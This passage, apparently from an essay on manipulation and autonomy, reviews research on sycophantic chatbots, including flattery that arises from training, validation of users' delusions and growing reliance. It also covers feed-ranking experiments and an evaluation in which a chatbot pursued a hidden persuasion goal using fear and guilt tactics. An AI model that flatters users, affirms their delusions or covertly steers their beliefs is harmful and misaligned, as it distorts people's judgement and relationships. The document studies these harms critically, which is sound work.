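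The strongest evidence on the other side is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing up an investment, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much money to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The sycophantic chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who had no chatbot. The effect shrank when Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot much more sycophantic, but the chatbot still did not drive people apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted it would.

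Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery, discount it, and learn from the rest of what the chatbot tells them. In terms of the earlier example, people would treat the chatbot's agreement as having a ratio close to 1. People who seldom used AI moved less towards each other, which fits this explanation because they would have had less practice at discounting flattery.

The result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a slanted adviser leaves people worse off than no adviser, but it is less reassuring in the man's case. A chatbot has a lot of information about investing that most people lack, so even its slanted advice contains something new. Its only information about the quarrel is what he has told it, so once it has agreed with him it can add little.

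Chatbots can also weaken beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants' average belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a conversation with AI, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in the control group. Whether a chatbot reinforces a belief therefore depends heavily on how its makers set it up.

### Reliance and the conversations that don't happen

Ibrahim and colleagues found clearer effects on people's relationships than on their opinions. After three weeks, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among participants who used the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as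 much time with them.

A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how this might start. After a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had talked their problem through enough, and they expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

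These effects are small, and the drop in satisfaction was an exploratory finding. But they suggest how the man could lose his brother without the chatbot making him more certain. If he feels understood and doesn't want to go over it all again, he doesn't call his sister, and he keeps the belief he started with because nobody has challenged it.

### What turns up in real conversations

Experiments last minutes or weeks and mostly involve people who are well. The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They used Claude itself to look for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations from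 one week in December 2025.

Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment.

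The details closely match the chatbot case. Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright fabrication. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. Most users who acted on a distorted belief, for example by ending a relationship, expressed no regret.

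Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their method would miss much of what builds up over months. They might have counted a hundred evening conversations about the brother as a hundred mild cases, or as none. Because their percentages are shares of conversations, the share of people affected could be considerably higher, as with Facebook's figures for bullying.

In extreme cases, people lose touch with reality. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. The chatbots commonly rephrased what the user had said, extended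 it, and told them how important it was. This goes beyond agreement, because the user gets back a larger claim than the one they made.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tests whether chatbots and users influenced each other. In its sample of delusional conversations, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users'. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. We can't infer from logs like these how common such spirals are, or how many of these people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

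### Flattery as a by-product of training

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash over how much the model flattered people. A BBC headline called the updated ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic. But GPT-4o was already giving flattering replies before the update, so withdrawing it would not have removed the problem entirely. When Cheng and colleagues needed flattering replies for their imagined disputes, they took them from a version released in November 2024. They got these replies without instructing the model to flatter anyone, by finding disputes in which it sided with someone whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong.

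Routine optimisation is enough to produce this tendency. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to come back for advice. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked disempowering them. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier ones higher. Shapira and colleagues showed that training can amplify such preferences, so a company that keeps whichever version users like best may unintentionally end up with a sycophantic model. Users will complain if the flattery becomes obvious, but the company might mistake milder flattery for an improvement.

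Evidence from 2026 suggests that sycophancy has persisted without getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one used in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Sharma and colleagues did find that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but they don't know whether the models or the users had changed.

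Market pressure may also work both for and against sycophancy. Participants in the economists' experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots on personal problems, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them best. People may want more agreement about their own lives than about their investments.

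### Flattery that people want

If people knowingly choose a chatbot that flatters them, it is less obvious that anyone is manipulating them. Chandra and colleagues quote a user from another study who had noticed the flattery and described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

If a nervous poet asks a chatbot to say something nice about her poem before a reading, and it does, it would be odd to call this manipulation. The influence isn't hidden, and she doesn't end up with a false belief about the poem, because she knows that praise she asked for is weak evidence of its quality.

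The man wants an independent opinion, and he enjoys hearing that he is right partly because he thinks he is getting one. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the one that challenged them as highly biased. Someone who mistakes flattery for an independent opinion has not agreed to be flattered, even if he likes it and would choose it again.

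Knowing about the problem in general may not protect a person from it. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but went on spiralling. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The first group trusted the reply less, but it influenced their judgement just as much. For this reason, Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that labelling chatbots as AI is a poor safeguard. A chatbot could reinforce someone's negative state of mind over months or years, through conversations that each seem insignificant, even if the person knows it is a machine.

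The economists' participants, by contrast, do seem to have corrected for flattery. Knowledge protects people to the extent that it helps them judge roughly how much each agreement should count. A notice saying "this is an AI" does little to help with that. Telling the man how often the chatbot sides with whichever brother is talking to it would be more useful.

### The friend who always agrees

People have always had friends and subordinates who tell them what they want to hear. Chandra and colleagues mention the yes-men around powerful people and "co-rumination", in which two teenagers keep validating each other's negative thoughts and both become more anxious and depressed. We might call a friend like this weak or a poor source of advice, but we wouldn't usually call him a manipulator. Calling a chatbot manipulative for the same behaviour therefore requires an explanation.

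Part of the answer is that the man knows his friend. He has probably watched him agree with everybody for twenty years, and takes his support as a sign of affection. The friend also gets bored with the subject by the tenth evening, and sooner or later he runs into the brother and hears the other side. These differences make the chatbot's agreement more likely to mislead, but they don't make it manipulative.

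The more important difference is the reason for the agreement. Suppose the friend has noticed that he gets invited to dinner whenever he takes the man's side, so he takes it whatever he really thinks. Most people would now say that he is manipulating the man, even if he uses exactly the same words as before. A chatbot is in a similar position if its training rewarded agreement because agreement brings approval and return visits. On the trickery account there would still be no manipulator, but on Klenk's view indifference to the man's reasons is enough for manipulation.

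Nobody could tell these two friends apart from a single conversation. One would have to know what each friend says to the brother, and whether he would keep agreeing if the dinners stopped. Researchers can test a chatbot in similar ways, by giving it each side of the same quarrel and by comparing it with a version trained without the reward for approval. A chatbot that passed both tests could still be kind by telling the man that losing touch with a brother is painful, without saying that his brother did it on purpose.

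## Long-run influence and personal autonomy

Parents, schools, novels and friends also change what people believe and want over many years, often too gradually for anyone to say when it happened. A woman may owe her love of gardening to her grandmother and her politics to a flatmate, and few people would say either of them manipulated her. Anyone who objects to the influence of a year of engagement-optimised videos has to explain how it differs from these ordinary influences.

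Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of personal autonomy, which means governing one's life by desires and values that are in some sense one's own. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody would be autonomous if this meant inventing them from nothing, because society and culture influence everyone deeply. People can also lack autonomy about only one thing. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, last revised 2025) gives the example of smokers who run their own lives in general but can't control their smoking. We can therefore ask whether the woman's distrust of her doctor is her own without doubting the rest of her decisions.

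### Desires that a person endorses

Structural accounts look at how a person's desires fit together at a given time. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires about which of these to act on. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so when he takes it he does something he disowns. According to the notes to Christman's entry, philosophers have adopted Frankfurt's account of free will as a model of autonomy. Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them.

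This test works well for overuse, because if the woman watched past the bedtime she had set herself, she would be in much the same position as the unwilling addict. But the test works badly for her opinion of her doctor. If someone asked her at the end of the year whether she wanted to distrust him, she would say yes, and many of her reasons would come from the videos.

Suppose we could measure her distrust on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the amount of distrust she considers reasonable. The videos raise her distrust by one point a week, and her idea of what is reasonable catches up a week later. After 50 weeks her distrust is at 50 and she considers 49 reasonable. The gap was never more than one point, so she would have roughly passed the structural test every week, although at the start she would have found a score of 50 absurd. If her distrust had jumped to 50 overnight, she would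 have faced a gap of 50 points and might have wondered what had happened to her. Comparing one's desires with one's standards is a good way to notice sudden influence, but gradual influence can change the standards too.

Critics of structural accounts have argued for decades that manipulation or oppression can distort someone's reflective judgements as much as their everyday desires, and that asking whether they endorse those judgements in turn only starts a regress. Dworkin tried to prevent this by requiring the process of identification to be independent, so that nothing influences it in a way that makes it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). This seems right, but to apply it we have to ask how the woman came to endorse her distrust, not only whether she does.

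### How a desire came about

Historical accounts of autonomy focus on how people acquired their values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value hard work, and her more relaxed colleague Beth. Their dean has Beth brainwashed overnight so that her values match Ann's. Beth wakes up endorsing her new devotion to work as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers, yet most people would say that only Ann's devotion is her own. Since the two now have the same values, the difference must lie in how they acquired them.

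Christman's version, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), depends on whether the person resisted the development of a desire, or would have resisted it had they paid attention to the process. It also requires that nothing stopped them from reflecting properly. Mele's own version concerns processes like Beth's, which bypass a person's capacity to control their mental life. His version might not apply to the feed, for the same reason that the bypassing account of manipulation doesn't. Christman's test fits the woman better, because she wasn't paying attention to how her viewing was changing and might have objected if she had been.

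What she would have said depends on when we ask her and what we tell her. We have to ask her as she was in January, because by December she might approve of the whole process, as converts tend to approve of their conversions. The explanation should describe the method but not the result, or people could veto any change of mind that they don't already want. For example, a devout student who learns that a philosophy course will make him lose his faith may refuse to take it, even if the teaching is entirely fair.

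### Four possible criteria

Together with the accounts of manipulation discussed earlier, these theories suggest four questions to ask about a long-run influence:

1. Would the person accept the process if someone explained it to them beforehand?
2. Does the influence build or weaken their ability to judge it?
3. Does the influencer's goal track their interests?
4. Can they leave cheaply?

The question about acceptance comes from Christman, with the restrictions just described. The question about judgement comes from Christman's requirement of proper reflection and Dworkin's requirement of independence. Both theories focus on the person influenced, with little about the influencer's goal, but that goal matters on views like Klenk's, where manipulators don't care whether they give people good reasons. Easy exit matters because autonomous people must be able to act on a change of mind, for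 example by giving up an app they have concluded is bad for them.

A history teacher might spend three years getting her pupils to ask how anyone knows what happened in the past. Many ten-year-olds would refuse these lessons if they had the choice, so the question about acceptance suits children poorly, and adults have to answer it for them. The teacher does very well on judgement, because pupils who have learned to question sources can also question her. Her goal is roughly what is good for them, although a school focused only on exam results may pull her away from it. But her pupils can't leave, because the law makes them attend. Hardly anyone would call her manipulative for that reason, so an influence can be innocent even if people can't easily leave it.

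A gripping novel might keep someone up until three in the morning. Readers know that novelists use suspense, and they buy thrillers for it. Reading a thriller has little effect on their ability to judge it. The novelist's motives are mixed, since ending every chapter on a cliffhanger may help sales more than it helps the reader. But readers can easily stop, and the book ends after 400 pages. Novels can also change people's convictions without argument, for instance by making readers feel for someone they would have despised, but many people read partly for that. It also helps that everyone gets the same book, because the text doesn't change to keep a reader who is about to stop, and her friends can read it too and tell her that the villain is a caricature.

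The language app is harder to judge. It counts how many days in a row a learner has practised, and the count resets to zero if she misses one. This seems fine for the first few months, because she installed the app to get a push, and daily practice is good both for her Spanish and for the company's figures. By day 700 she may be doing the easiest lesson at five to midnight just to keep her streak. She might learn more by talking to a Spanish neighbour, but the company would count that as lost engagement, and if she left the app she would lose a streak that matters only because the company invented it. The same feature can therefore be harmless in the first month and objectionable in the second year, even if its design hasn't changed.

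| | Accepts the process if explained | Ability to judge it | Goal tracks the person's interests | Cheap exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Adults must answer for young pupils | Builds it | Mostly | No |
| Gripping novel | Yes | Little effect | Partly | Yes |
| Language app with streaks | Yes at first, less clear later | Little effect, or weakens it slightly | At first | Less so as the streak grows |
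| Video feed | Probably for comedy, doubtful for medicine | Weakens it if the sample is lopsided | Only where watch time does | On any one night |
| Agreeable chatbot | Doubtful if he wants an independent opinion | Weakens it if he stops asking others | Only where approval does | Yes at first, less so if he comes to rely on it |

None of the criteria settles a case alone. Pupils can't freely leave a teacher, a novel doesn't improve its readers' judgement, and almost everything sold has a partly commercial goal. The feed and the chatbot look worse because their weaknesses reinforce each other. Someone who is losing the ability to judge an influence is also less likely to leave it, and the company has little reason to warn them because it counts their staying as success. A compulsory school, by contrast, can do some good even when pupils resent it, because it gives them the means to criticise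 it later.

These judgements rest partly on guesses about what users would accept, what they want and how easily they can leave. Researchers have tested some of these guesses.

### How much of their own use people endorse

The structural test is whether people act as they want to want to act, and economists can measure something close to this. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020. An app on their phones recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. In a baseline survey, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

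The researchers gave a random group of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, and people usually could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 78% set limits that restricted their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This behaviour makes more sense if people expected to do something they would later disown than if they were simply doing what they wanted.

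In a separate treatment, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less. This suggests that app use is habit-forming, meaning that using the apps now makes people want to use them more later.

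Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results in an economic model. From the limits alone, they estimate that self-control problems add 22 minutes a day. But overuse also strengthens the habit, which leads to more overuse later. Including this effect raises the estimate to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. In *Digital addiction*, their 2026 brief for the Hamilton Project, they estimate that the added time varies widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

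The 31% depends on simplifying assumptions, such as linear demand, and the participants were not typical Americans, although reweighting the sample to match the country more closely raised the estimate. The data also come from the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms. More importantly for manipulation, the experiment did not compare designs, so we can't tell from it how much of the overuse comes from ranking and autoplay and how much from ordinary weakness of will, which people also show with television and crisps. People can also use something too much and still be glad that it exists. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year across American users, but they cite estimates that a single platform gives its users benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion. They add that habit formation need not make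 anyone worse off, since it can reflect learning, as it does in the language app's good months.

### What people see and what they say they want

Researchers can more easily study whether a feed's goal matches its users' interests one post at a time. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users saw these tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

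Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and they left users feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with engagement-based ranking. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general, but not to which political tweets they wanted.

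More recent evidence is consistent with this. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users how important they found 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They then correlated each person's ranking of these values with the values expressed in posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, but −0.15 for the subset of those posts that the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a second study.

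Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason X's feed doesn't match its users' values more closely. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did so less, probably because people often reply to argue. Yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If this explanation is right, X could bring the feed closer to its users' values without asking them anything, by changing which behaviour it counts. The researchers have not tested this experimentally.

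Both studies measured effects at a single point in time, so neither shows how a year of such ranking affects people. Milli and colleagues note that other experiments found no lasting effect of ranking algorithms on political attitudes.

### The cost of leaving alone

People can easily close an app for the night but may find it hard to give it up while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with final samples of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users at American colleges. They first asked how much money students would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while others kept theirs. Students wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, from which economists would usually conclude that the apps make their users better off.

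The students then chose whether all participants at their university, including themselves, should deactivate their accounts. With no money on offer, 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users preferred this to no change. On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 for it and Instagram users $6, although the median Instagram user would have wanted to be paid $10.

A little arithmetic shows how both answers can be sincere. If we count a world in which nobody at the university has TikTok as zero, then using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user. Since that user would need $55 to quit alone, being the only one without it must be worth:

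−$24 − $55 = −$79

People stay on the platforms, even though staying is bad for them, because leaving on their own would be worse. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked students why they still used the platforms, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them for everyone, so the result does not just reflect a general dislike of technology.

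The numbers may not hold for students in general. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused may value the apps more. The mass deactivation also depended on recruiting two thirds of a university's students. This never happened, although students in the Instagram survey had, on average, estimated a 45% chance that it would.

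A trap of this kind isn't manipulation in itself. Leaving is hard mainly because of other users, just as it would be hard to give up a language that everyone around you speaks. But the trap weakens companies' common defence that people who objected to a feed would simply leave. Bursztyn and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to make life worse for people who don't use their product, for instance by making it obvious who is left out.

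### Whether to trust what people say

Many economists would trust what people do more than what they say. People can tell a researcher that they want less outrage and more science without giving anything up, and saying so makes them look good. Their answers also depend on the question. Although 60% of the TikTok users chose a mass deactivation at their university, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% chose the deactivation and 57% preferred a world without the platform. The two questions differ in scale and duration, but a company could fairly ask which answer it should respect.

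People's behaviour can be a misleading guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host, who is attentive and means well, concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, then goes home wishing he had eaten fewer. A company that only wanted to please its users could make the same mistake if it learned about them from engagement alone.

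The limit tool partly answers the economists' objection, because setting a limit is also behaviour. The conflict is then between two things people do, one in the moment and one a day ahead. It isn't obvious that the choice made ahead is always the truer one, since some people plan to be more virtuous than they have reason to be. But an account of autonomy has to include that choice, which a formula that predicts watch time leaves out. Weaker tools may not help much. Jongepier and Klenk admit that one of them has screen-time warnings and happily dismisses them, while the other deleted email from their phone and now logs in through the browser.

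Giving people what they say they want would still leave some worries about long-run influence. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the tweets that each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility overall, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Such a feed might therefore please people more and reinforce their beliefs just as much, although the simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person.

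The gradual-influence problem also affects the surveys. When people have used a feed for years, it may have shaped what they want, so their satisfaction can't show that it left their judgement intact, and their regret may understate what they would once have objected to. We would need a record of what the woman with the sleep videos wanted before the feed began influencing her to find out whether she would have accepted what it did. The limits that participants set on their own phones are a small record of this kind, but they applied only from one day to the next.

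## Showing influence when no single output can be blamed

If the woman in the feed case complained, company staff who checked her videos one by one would find nothing to remove. To find out whether the feed changes people in the way she suspects, they would have to compare designs. They could randomly assign users to the current ranking formula or an alternative, wait several months, and count how many people in each group stopped taking a medicine.

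The assignment has to be random because heavy users of a feed differ from light users in many other ways. People who already distrust doctors may seek out videos about bad ones, so a survey in which heavy viewers were more distrustful would not show which came first. When chance decides who gets which formula, the groups start out alike on average, and only the formula differs systematically between them. The effect of the design is then a subtraction:

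average effect = average outcome under formula A − average outcome under formula B

This comparison can show that a design influenced people even if nobody can name the video responsible. It can't show how the design affected a particular person, because each user gets only one formula and nobody can observe how she would have turned out under the other. It can also miss effects that cancel out. If formula A made 100 people trust doctors more and another 100 trust them less by the same amount, the average would not change.

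Nor would a difference prove that formula A manipulates people, since those who stopped taking a medicine might have learned about real side effects.

### Switching the algorithm off

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a team of academics run experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which a random group saw the newest posts first for three months, instead of the order that the platforms' algorithms chose.

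Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one changed what people saw and did. Figures in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) imply that people with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than people who kept the ranked one. On Facebook, the chronological group saw 43% less uncivil content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement about issues, or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters).

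In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, groups and pages on their own political side. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. After up to three months, none of the eight attitudes chosen in advance had changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, that would rule out shifts of 2.4 points or more, but not smaller ones.

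These results count against the idea that a ranked feed quickly turns people against their opponents, but they are weaker evidence about influence over many years. Most studies would miss an effect of 0.03 standard deviations every three months, yet it would add up to 1.2 standard deviations in ten years if none of it faded. A three-month experiment can't measure whether it would fade over that time.

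Researchers also dispute which version of the algorithm the chronological feed was compared with. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% in this period. For part of the study, the control group therefore had an algorithm that limited misinformation more than usual. Bagchi and colleagues concede that the dates don't match perfectly, and that a surge of election misinformation could complicate their estimate. Their criticism mainly concerns what people saw, and does not show that people's attitudes would have changed under the normal algorithm.

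### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once. It removes some angry posts and adds some unreliable ones, so the effects might offset each other. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content. (*Science* published the study in 2025 under another title.)

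In the summer of 2024, researchers recruited American users of X to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others for seven days, while control groups kept their usual feeds. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

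Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the first and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. But the effects went in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts were responsible, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results.

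The study also offers some evidence that such influence is hidden. When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that nobody had made. The participants knew they were in an experiment and had installed the extension themselves, so ordinary users would have even less reason to notice a new ranking formula.

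Nobody knows how long the shift lasted. Participants in the hostile condition reported more anger and sadness while using the feed, but a survey taken the day after the treatment ended found no significant difference in the emotions participants associated with the past week on social media. Feelings towards the other party did still differ in that survey.

### Switching an algorithm on

In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two settings and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

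Switching on X's algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved their opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combined several topics. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

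The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people follow. It showed more posts from political activists, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore still sees posts from accounts it led them to follow.

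This can mislead researchers. Suppose an algorithm moves users' views on some topic from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale in their first six months, and the views then stay there. If researchers switch it on for some new users, they will find an effect of 10 points. If they switch it off for some long-standing users, those users will stay at 30, like the users who still have it, and the researchers will find no effect. Both experiments would be sound, but only the first would measure how far the algorithm had moved people's views. Similarly, if the woman in the feed case turned off personalised ranking in December, she would still follow the accounts it had led her to and still distrust her doctor.

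Gauthier and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because people's initial settings were not randomly assigned. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and they might also have cared more about controlling what they saw. The difference between switching on and switching off remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

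### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the other party | Other political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed switched off | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | 2.11 points warmer or 2.48 colder | Not measured |
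| Gauthier and colleagues, off | Ranked feed switched off | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, on | Ranked feed switched on | 7 weeks | No significant change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Two teams switched off a ranked feed, on different platforms and in different years, and neither found a change in political attitudes. Views on current events changed when researchers switched a feed on, and feelings about the other party changed when researchers directly changed how much hostile content people saw. Opinions about a recent investigation are probably also easier to shift in a few weeks than decades-old party loyalties. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics, the leaders of the academic team that worked with Meta had suggested that three months might be too short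 to show an effect, or that the platforms had been around for too long.

All of these experiments leave out effects that work through other people. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that a user who switches to a chronological feed still sees posts by friends whose own feeds an algorithm ranks. Milli and colleagues add that ranking may change what people post, by rewarding some kinds of post with attention. If thousands of creators have learned from a formula that videos about bad doctors do well, switching the formula off for one viewer won't make those videos disappear. Researchers could measure these effects only by changing the formula for whole communities and comparing them.

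These studies measured political attitudes, not health decisions, so none of them tested the feed case directly. They do support two claims the case depends on: ranking can change people's views without their noticing, and the change can outlast the ranking. They don't show that a feed can take someone step by step from bedtime routines to refusing a medicine.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

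Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the chatbot evaluation mentioned earlier, measures manipulative tactics separately from changes in belief or behaviour. It treats a manipulative tactic as a harm in the process, even if it fails, because it disrespects a person's ability to decide for themselves. It uses changes in belief or behaviour as a stand-in for harm in the outcome, since causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical.

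Nine studies with 10,101 people used Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either discussed it with the chatbot for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with written arguments. The chatbot always had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In one version, it was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it had the same goal but was not told to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

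In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of eight tactics when the chatbot was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions changed people's minds on policy about equally well, and both did better than the cards. Results on investments were similar, except that the version with the tactics did more to strengthen views people already held. With supplements, the version with the tactics persuaded more people to change sides, and the version without them did less than the cards to strengthen existing preferences.

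Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other people or groups. But the researchers did not assign these tactics individually, so the chatbot may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

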